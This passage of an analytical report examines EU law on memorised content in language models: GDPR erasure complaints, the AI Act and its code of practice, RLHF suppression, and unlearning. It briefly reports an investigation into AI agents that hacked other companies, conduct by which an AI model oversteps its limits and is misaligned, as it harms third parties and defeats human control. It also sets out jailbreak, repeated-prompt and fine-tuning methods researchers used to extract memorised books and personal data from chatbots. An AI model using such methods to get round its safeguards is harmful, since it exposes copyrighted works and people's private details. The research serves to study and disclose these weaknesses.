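Grasshoff and colleagues surveyed the literature, without running experiments, and conclude that effectively enforcing either right is currently infeasible. That seems about right for large chatbots, but it is too strong for a small model whose developer has kept good records. The unlearning methods in both studies also start from training examples to be removed, and Holmen may not have any.

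### The Italian fine and the move to Ireland

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats, it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true. In April it offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI met certain conditions, including giving people a tool for correcting false statements about them or, where correction was technically impossible, for having their data erased. Erasure works as a fallback only if it is easier than correction, which is true of a database but doubtful for an invented statement.

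In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found five infringements, none of which concerned false statements: OpenAI had not reported the bug to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had not informed people properly, had not checked users' ages and had not run an earlier campaign as ordered.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to take it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main establishment in one member state deals mainly with that country's authority in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in February 2024, nine months before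 the fine. The Garante argued that the infringements were already complete by then. The court replied that if an authority has not taken its final decision when the company settles in Ireland, the case must move there.

The court didn't examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), still considers the result in practice a defeat on the merits for the Garante. That is fair about the fine, but the Irish authority can still investigate, and the Garante had already sent it the files on infringements the Garante considered ongoing.

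The ruling also weakens an argument in Holmen's complaint. noyb had addressed the complaint to OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office, where it could find only 22 employees, mostly in sales and customer service, had no real say over the model. It accused OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish authority, and cited the Garante as an authority that had acted despite the Dublin office. The Irish authority took over the case from Datatilsynet as lead authority by the end of June 2025. In November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with no log entry since the handover.

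## The AI Act and its code of practice: duties on copyright and harmful content

The AI Act contains no general right to have data erased, so Holmen could not have used it to get rid of the story about his sons. It treats AI much like other products. Companies have to meet its requirements if they want to offer an AI model or system in the EU, and public authorities check whether they do. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force alongside the Act. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, reworded that paragraph but kept the rule. (This regulation is already law, unlike the part of the Omnibus package that would change the GDPR.)

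The Act contains a few narrow duties to delete data. For example, people who take part in real-world tests of high-risk systems can ask for their personal data to be deleted. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data, such as health records, to find and correct bias in AI, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The article doesn't mention copies in a model's weights. If a company corrects a bias by training its model further on the sensitive data, the model may memorise some of it, and the GDPR would apply to whatever is left in the model.

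The Act distinguishes between models, such as GPT-4o, and systems built around them, such as ChatGPT. Four sets of rules matter for memorised or harmful content.

| Provision | Main requirement | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Copyright policy and public summary of training data | All general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 |
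| Article 5, as amended | No sexual images of people without consent, or of children | All AI systems | December 2026 |
| Articles 10 and 15 | Data quality, accuracy and security | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with Articles 53 and 55. These models include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were at issue in the GEMA case.

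### Copyright in the Act and the code

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the market. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. According to IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance*, creators will hopefully be able to use the summary to check whether a developer trained on their works. But the summary doesn't show whether the model has memorised a particular work. Researchers could extract nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Llama but almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, although both books were in its training data.

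The Act leaves open what a copyright policy should contain. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out five measures. Companies that sign promise to write down their copyright policy, and not to bypass paywalls or crawl websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale pirates. They also promise to obey machine-readable opt-outs, prevent infringing outputs and handle complaints. The promises about crawling cover only crawlers that the company runs or commissions, so they probably wouldn't stop a developer from downloading a ready-made collection like Books3. The chapter leaves such downloads to copyright law.

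The measure on outputs covers memorised text. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, warn users about such uses. The commitment applies whether the company runs the model in its own chatbot or supplies it to someone else. A developer that supplies the weights can't rely on its own filter to block infringing outputs, so it may have to change how it trains the model. The chapter doesn't specify how, and it doesn't mention memorisation or unlearning.

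Earlier drafts of the code went further. According to Taylor Wessing's *GPAI code of practice* (2025), the second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, and the law firm called their removal from the third a "welcome relief". Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI code* notes that the third draft still asked for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising copyrighted content to the point where it repeatedly produces infringing outputs. Communia (2025) points out that the final version has no measure on memorisation in the model.

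The experts removed memorisation from the code four months before the Munich court held, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are unlawful copies. A company can fully follow the code's measure on outputs and still infringe copyright because of what its model's weights contain. Peukert and Castets-Renard allowed for this by stating that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to interpret.

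An organisation such as GEMA can complain that a signatory to the code has broken its commitments, and the signatory must respond carefully and within a reasonable time. But a complaint that a model contains a song, without producing it, doesn't describe a broken commitment. Companies may do more than the text requires. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*, signatories have met to compare ways of reducing copyright risks in outputs, including measures taken during data selection and training.

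### Dangerous knowledge and the safety chapter

Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could do serious harm across the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attacks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers these duties in the code, was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under them. Its lead drafters also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

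Signatories of this chapter must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Memorised instructions for making a poison or growing a virus matter mainly under the first of these. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images appear only as examples of further risks to consider. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Disclosing a private person's address does not meet that condition, because even GPT-2 could repeat people's contact details.

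For each systemic risk, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It compares the result with a limit it has set itself, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and assess the risk again. The chapter lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples. The first is filtering and cleaning the training data, although the example given is data that could teach a model unwanted tendencies, not dangerous knowledge. Others include filters on inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and staged access, such as not publishing the weights at first. The last entry covers other emerging methods, which could include unlearning, though the list doesn't name it.

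Any safeguard must be robust enough against people who try to get round it, and this requirement matters more than the list. The chapter names two ways of getting round a safeguard: jailbreaking, which uses prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, and further training. How robust the safeguard must be also depends on how the company releases the model. For a chatbot on the company's own servers, a good filter and refusal training may be enough, since the company can watch for misuse and close accounts. Filters and refusal training give little protection for an open-weight model. Unlearning would also have to withstand jailbreaking and further training, and experiments on hazardous knowledge have tested whether it does.

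Companies must normally also give outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then measure what the model can do without its refusal training, which makes it harder for a company to present a dangerous model as harmless because it usually refuses to answer. One of the chapter's recitals also encourages companies to develop precise methods, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, a goal that unlearning researchers largely share.

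### Who signed and what signing changes

The Commission's list of signatories, as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which makes the Llama models, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), such a company can show in other ways that it complies. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to show this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But under the code's own terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, even with the AI Act.

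### High-risk systems

Articles 10 and 15 apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because its model has memorised something. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity, including technical measures against "confidentiality attacks".

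The Act doesn't define that term. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, take it to cover any attack that makes a model reveal its training data. On this reading, which seems right, Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a rule on memorised personal data. Suppose a company trains a recruitment system on old applications, and an outsider can extract an applicant's medical history from it with a few prompts. The company would have to fix this, but Article 15 doesn't require it to remove the history from the weights. It could instead filter the answers or restrict who may query the system, if that worked well enough.

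Marino and colleagues consider differential privacy the safest solution, because adding noise during training gives a mathematical guarantee against such attacks. They see unlearning as useful mainly for companies that can't retrain, such as those that built their system on someone else's model. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

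### The ban on sexual images without consent

In July 2026 the European Union added two bans to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material.

Both bans apply to a provider if making such material is the system's purpose. They also apply if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make it without "significant technical modification" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A business or other organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks either ban only if it uses the system to make such material.

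This harm depends little on memorisation. An image generator can turn an uploaded photograph of a woman into a nude image even if its training data included no pictures of her, because it combines her face with what it has learned about bodies from many other images. There may be no specific images a developer could put in a forget set to prevent this.

The recital explaining the bans lists possible safeguards for providers, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, limits on use and a procedure for reporting abuse, but doesn't mention unlearning. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Legislators therefore explicitly accepted suppression methods, such as refusal training and filters, for one of the few kinds of content that the Act bans outright.

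The words "significant technical modification" could still give developers a reason to change a model's weights. If users of an open-weight image generator can switch off its filter by deleting a line of code, its developer will struggle to argue that the deletion is a significant modification. Training the model for days to restore a missing ability is more likely to qualify.

### Enforcement since August 2026

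The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that month that the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and get access to it (Article 92), require a company to correct a problem (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher of the two applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The fine for breaking one of the bans in Article 5 can be up to 7% of turnover or €35 million.

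The Commission can also take a model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for an open-weight one.

The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The AI Office can inspect the company's EU offices and make binding any remedy the company offers. A company under investigation could in principle offer to make its model unlearn something, and would risk a fine if it broke that commitment once it was binding. Members of the public can complain to the AI Office about breaches of the Act involving these systems. According to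 Yicai, businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain through a separate channel if they believe its provider falls short on matters such as copyright policy. Neither kind of complaint gives the complainant a right to have anything removed from a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers an investigation concerning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. The investigation does not concern memorised text. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such hacking incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

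The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The experts behind the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. The office has hacking agents to investigate, so it is unlikely to spend much time on song lyrics in a model's weights, and rightholders will probably keep going to court.

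### Whether the Act requires unlearning

Technical papers on unlearning often cite the AI Act as a reason for developing it. Ren and colleagues, for instance, cite Article 53 and the GDPR's right to erasure, and conclude that these provisions "highlight the growing need for machine unlearning techniques". Of the two, only the right to erasure requires deletion. Article 53 requires a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and unlearning a book wouldn't change the summary, since the developer would still have trained on it.

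Marino and colleagues, who favour unlearning, argue more cautiously that it could help companies comply with the Act. They ask legislators to endorse it explicitly for that purpose, which suggests that the Act does not already require it.

They count a method as unlearning only if it changes the weights, and use a stricter definition than the one by Ren and colleagues, which compares only a model's outputs. Training involves chance, so retraining without the forget set could produce many slightly different models. Let $\nu(B)$ be the probability that retraining produces a model in some set $B$, and $\mu(B)$ the probability that the unlearning method does. The method is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearner if, for every such set,

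$$\mu(B)\le e^{\epsilon}\nu(B)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(B)\le e^{\epsilon}\mu(B)+\delta.$$

If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given model, and the unlearning is exact. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, any result can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. The definition applies to the models themselves, so checking it would reveal text that stays hidden in the weights. That check would take far too much computing for a large model, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

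The AI Act doesn't ask for anything like this guarantee. Its standards are mostly about results, such as an appropriate level of accuracy or an acceptable risk. Marino and colleagues accordingly suggest judging unlearning by whether it fixes the problem in question, and identify six possible uses. (Article 9, which appears in several of them, requires risk management for high-risk systems.)

| Possible use | Articles | A main obstacle |
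|---|---|---|
| Make a system more accurate by forgetting wrong or outdated data | 9, 15 | Developers struggle to find all the bad data, and removing only some of it may backfire |
| Reduce bias | 9, 55 | Unlearning can't supply data that were missing |
| Protect confidential training data | 9, 15, 55 | Forgetting one record can expose similar ones |
| Undo data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training data | 15 | Current methods mostly fail |
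| Prevent other harmful outputs | 9, 55 | The model may piece dangerous knowledge together from what is left |
| Prevent outputs that infringe copyright | 53 | Similar text or images may still appear |

The last obstacle is that even a model fully retrained without official pictures of Spider-Man can learn what he looks like from fan art and descriptions, and then draw him closely enough to infringe copyright. Marino and colleagues also report that developers dealing with copyright currently rely more on prompts and moderation than on unlearning, because the available unlearning methods aren't good enough.

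They describe two breaches that unlearning would not cure. In one, a high-risk system's training data do not meet the requirements of Article 10, and changing the model afterwards does not improve the data. They acknowledge that this is their own interpretation and that the company might still have to remove the data's effect on the model. In that case, unlearning would be cheaper than retraining.

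The second is training on a work whose owner had opted out of text and data mining. Marino and colleagues assume that the breach happens when the developer uses the work, so unlearning comes too late. That is right about the copies made for training. But under the Munich ruling, which came after their paper, unlearning could still end the infringement in the weights. The duty to end it would come from copyright law rather than the AI Act.

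The Act comes nearest to requiring unlearning when a company wants to publish the weights of a very capable model that has learned how to make weapons. Once the weights are public, people can remove the model's filters and refusals, so the knowledge has to be missing from the weights or very hard to restore. Even then, the company could instead filter the training data before building the model, or keep the weights private.

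## RLHF and refusals: memorised text in safety-trained chatbots

When asked to recite a copyrighted novel, a commercial chatbot usually declines or offers a summary. Developers suppress memorised text mostly through further training, often backed by an output filter. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly recovered memorised text, including people's contact details and nearly the whole of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, from models trained not to repeat it.

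### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a model that has finished its main training and will continue any text. The developer then takes three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. For a request to recite a song, the developer's guidelines might tell them to prefer a polite refusal to the lyrics.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$.
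3. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores.

The scores in step 2 have a precise meaning. The reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of three points means about 95%.

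Reward models make mistakes, and a language model that only chased high scores would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0$ is the starting model and $p$ the model in training, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that $p$ generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$ over those answers. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the divergence.

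Both terms depend only on how likely the model is to give each answer to the training prompts, not on what text its weights store. Two sets of weights that produce identical answers to those prompts therefore get the same result under this formula, even if only one of them still contains a song. Training might erase the song by accident, but the formula doesn't reward erasing it, and the KL term discourages any change in the model's answers that doesn't improve the score.

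The ideal solution to this maximisation problem is known:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its score. Suppose the starting model recites a memorised verse with a probability of 0.6, the reward model scores the verse five points below every other answer, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The verse then becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the other answers, and its probability falls to roughly one in 15,000. Someone who tests the prompt a few hundred times will probably never see it.

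But if a user words the request so oddly that the reward model wouldn't classify it as a request for lyrics, the verse would get the same score as every other response. The factors would then cancel, and the probability would be 0.6 again.

Real training only approximates this solution. A refusal learned for one song usually carries over to others, and developers also use other methods, such as training directly on examples of good refusals. The formula still helps explain why suppressed text can come back under an unusual prompt, and why its probability never quite reaches zero even under a familiar one.

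### Training data from ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated model then used in ChatGPT. It appeared safe when given ordinary prompts. Only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to a 50-token passage that the researchers could find in nine terabytes of web text, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model without the conversational training.

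The researchers then found a repetitive prompt that made the model stop writing like a chatbot and produce text resembling web pages. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included paragraphs from novels, whole poems and someone's email signature with their contact details. Memorised personal data appeared in 16.9% of the outputs that the researchers checked for it.

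The method couldn't target a particular person's details, such as a home address, and instead returned a random sample of text from the web. That makes it less alarming for any one person, but it doesn't help the company much under the European Data Protection Board's anonymity test, which covers everyone in the training data and includes accidental disclosure.

A second experiment in the same paper matters more for how companies prove compliance. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the related model without conversational training completed 75%. So a company that ran this standard memorisation test on its finished chatbot would have missed more than nine-tenths of these memorised passages. Testing the model before its chat training would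 have been far more informative, but OpenAI hadn't published that version.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and thanked the company for working with them on a fix. Stopping one kind of prompt from working would not by itself have removed any of the 10,000 passages from the model's weights.

### Whole books from four chatbots

Two years later, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models, all since superseded, on 13 books, 11 of which were under copyright in the United States. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

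Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a program that sent slightly altered versions of the request until the model complied. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the first step |
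|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, and for a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training had ended. The second failure is expected if the method recovers only memorised text.

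The table can't be used to rank the four companies' safeguards, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the single best run. GPT-4.1 looks good because it stopped at the end of the first chapter, but requests it had refused sometimes succeeded later. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. GPT-4.1 also wrote long stretches of imitation *Game of Thrones*, with the right characters and plot but none of the original passages. The 100-word test doesn't count such text, though copyright can cover more than exact wording.

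For two of the four models, the first step in extracting a Harry Potter book was a plain request, and Gemini produced three-quarters of the book for less than the price of a second-hand copy. Hardly anyone is likely to read novels this way, since extraction can cost a hundred dollars and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book. The filters missed the obvious pattern of requests for the next piece of the same book, often hundreds in a row. A better filter could have compared the accumulated text with the book.

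Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application, but companies routinely retire old models and the paper doesn't link the withdrawal to the notification. When the 90-day waiting period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

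### Fine-tuning brings the text back

Both of these experiments relied on prompts, so a company could hope to fix the problem with better refusals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned three models to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a company selling a writing assistant might well do. They then gave the models summaries of scenes from other books and asked for excerpts in each author's style, without including any passage from the books in the prompts.

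Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed such instructions without copying. Across 81 books, matching runs of five or more words covered about 7% of the text, and the longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, it reproduced long passages by unrelated authors, with matches covering 92% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly.

The paper's headline figures, up to 85–90% of a book, need careful interpretation because they combine matches from 100 answers to each prompt and count matches as short as five words. In the experiments across authors, average coverage was about 49%, but only 5.6% of the matched text was in runs of more than 50 words, which is roughly 3% of a typical book. The evidence for *Coraline* is much stronger, because runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of it.

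Murakami's novels don't contain *Coraline*, so the fine-tuning can't have supplied the text. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned on other material and tested the resulting models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had very little effect. They argue that the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their original training, and that more training on familiar text makes other text learned then retrievable again. This explanation is plausible, but Woolf's and Murakami's novels are also better written than the machine-written stories, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of prose quality.

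The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights from before and after chat training, so Liu and colleagues could test the same books at each stage. In the original model, coverage reached 92%, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Chat training reduced coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Coverage of two French novels also recovered, although all the fine-tuning text was in English.

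These results are hard to reconcile with what companies told the US Copyright Office in 2023. OpenAI wrote that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google wrote that there is "no copy of the training data" in the model. One could still dispute what counts as a "copy", as OpenAI did in Munich. Anthropic was more guarded in its stock-market prospectus of October 2026. The blog post *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company as saying that courts have not authoritatively settled how certain copyright doctrines apply to AI training.

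### Suppression under each legal duty

Whether suppression is enough depends on whether a duty concerns the model's answers or what the company keeps in the weights.

| Duty | What it concerns | Can suppression meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act code, measure on outputs | Answers | Yes, if it works well enough |
| Munich ruling, ban on copies in the model | Weights | Probably not |
| Anonymity test under the GDPR | Weights and answers | Very unlikely for a general chatbot |
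| Erasure under the GDPR | Any personal data the company holds | Unsettled |

The code of practice asks for "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against infringing outputs, so it accepts suppression and doesn't demand perfection. A company whose model gave way only after 5,179 automated attempts could reasonably say that it had done its part. It would be much harder to say this of a model that recited most of *Harry Potter* on request. (xAI, which makes Grok, didn't sign the copyright chapter, so it would have to defend its policy in some other way.)

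The fine-tuning experiments could greatly help claimants show that a model's weights contain copies of their works. Simple questions like GEMA's stop working as evidence once a company suppresses the lyrics. But Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind some of the chatbots in GEMA's case, through OpenAI's own paid service. GEMA could fine-tune the model on lyrics by other songwriters. If it then produced "Atemlos", that would be strong evidence that the song was already in the weights. OpenAI would object that nobody uses ChatGPT like this, and could cite the Munich court's wording about "statistically probable" sequences. It could also stop offering fine-tuning for the model.

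The anonymity test is even harder for companies to meet because it covers direct extraction from the weights as well as ordinary queries. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have failed on queries alone, since $200 of them was enough to get people's details. Its low score on the standard test would have been poor evidence of anonymity. A developer that claims anonymity based on tests of a finished chatbot should expect an authority to ask for the same tests on the model before its refusal training.

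Erasure is the least settled of the four. France's data protection authority accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, but the GDPR distinguishes erasure from restriction. A court that followed the French view would still have to ask whether the suppression works. Refusal training alone has a poor record of preventing memorised text from coming out. An output filter that looks for one person's address is a stronger candidate, because it checks what the model has written and doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded.

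### The best case for suppression

The best legal argument for accepting a filter as erasure comes from *Google Spain*. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority about two newspaper notices from 1998. They announced a property auction to recover his social security debts, and they came up whenever someone searched Google for his name. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, but upheld the one against Google.

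In 2014 the Court of Justice agreed that Google might have to remove the links even though the notices stayed online. It reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured profile of them, which can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. Google only had to stop showing the links in searches for the name. The page's contents could stay in Google's index, and other searches could still lead to it.

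That last point makes the comparison more favourable to AI companies. One can compare the weights to Google's index, which Google controls, rather than to the newspaper's website. The Court required Google to break the connection between a name and some information about the person, not to purge the index, and a filter on a chatbot does much the same. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court also treated the removal of search results as part of the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. It accepted that an imperfect barrier could be enough if it at least "seriously discouraged" people in the EU from reaching the links through foreign versions of Google.

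Suppression also has practical advantages. Like name blocking, a filter works quickly and can stop invented statements as well as memorised ones. The company behind a closed model can apply its filter to every use, including versions that customers have fine-tuned. Gemini's filter kept running after Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model, and it often returned an empty answer instead of a copyrighted passage. Even so, the researchers got matches covering 85% of *Sapiens*, one of the books that triggered the filter.

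The comparison with Google is weak in several ways, though. The Court let the newspaper page stay online partly because a separate publisher had its own right to publish it, and readers could have good reasons to find it by other routes. A private woman's home address inside a language model has no such publisher and hardly any other legitimate use. The company that answers her request also chose the training data and holds the weights. The argument works better for true information about public figures, which may be fair to include in an answer about an event but not in every answer about the person.

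The older law also helped Google, because the 1995 directive applied in *Google Spain* gave people a right to "rectification, erasure or blocking", while Article 17 of the GDPR mentions only erasure. This difference isn't decisive, given what the Court held in 2019, but a claimant would certainly raise it.

To remove a search result, Google needs the page's URL and the name that people search for, but a chatbot filter has to recognise the information in any wording or language, even when it is spread over several answers. The filter also needs a reference to compare the answers with. Gemini's filter named the book it had detected, and Liu and colleagues infer from this that Google keeps copies of the books it detects, though it might keep only digital fingerprints of the text. A company that filters out someone's address therefore usually has to keep that address in some form, even though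 the aim is to erase it.

*Google Spain* concerns personal data, so it does not help a defendant against GEMA. American copyright law has a rough equivalent in the Google Books case, where a court allowed Google to keep full scans of books because users saw only snippets and the scans were well protected. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to apply a functional test, which would also favour developers who suppress memorised text well. But the Google Books ruling rested on fair use, a broad American exception that EU copyright law lacks, so the Munich court had no comparable way to excuse a well-protected copy.

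For a closed model, a court could sensibly accept a filter in response to some erasure requests, provided that the company had tested the filter against attempts to bypass it and that removing the data was not feasible. This reasoning does not apply to models that people can download. Google could change its search results because every search went through its servers, whereas someone who runs Llama 3.1 405B on their own hardware does not go through Meta's filters. The downloaded weights do retain the refusal training, but Liu and colleagues largely undid such training by fine-tuning on Murakami novels. If a downloadable model has memorised someone's address, the developer has to remove it before publishing the weights.

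## Unlearning novels and invented authors: the main methods and tests

In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers announced that they had removed the content of the Harry Potter books from a Llama 2 model. If developers could do this reliably, they could take a song or an address out of the weights without retraining. The Munich copyright order requires such removal, as does a strict reading of the GDPR's right to erasure. But other researchers soon found traces of Harry Potter in the model, and several later unlearning methods also turned out to hide content that was still in the weights.

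### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, worked with a chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. They decided against simply penalising the model for predicting the text of the books. In a passage such as "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the prediction of "Harry" would mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is", which has nothing to do with the novels. And if they made "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would switch to "Hermione".

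They instead estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict, and trained Llama 2 to predict that. They combined two estimates. For the first, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned even more towards Harry Potter. Tokens whose scores rose in the copy are probably specific to the books. If $v$ is the original model's score for a token and $v'$ the copy's, the new score is

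$$v-5\max(v'-v,\,0).$$

If more training on the books raises a token's score from 10 to 12, the method sets that score to 0. Tokens whose scores don't rise keep their original scores. The method works badly where the original model already gives the next word a probability near 1, because more training on the books then changes the scores little.

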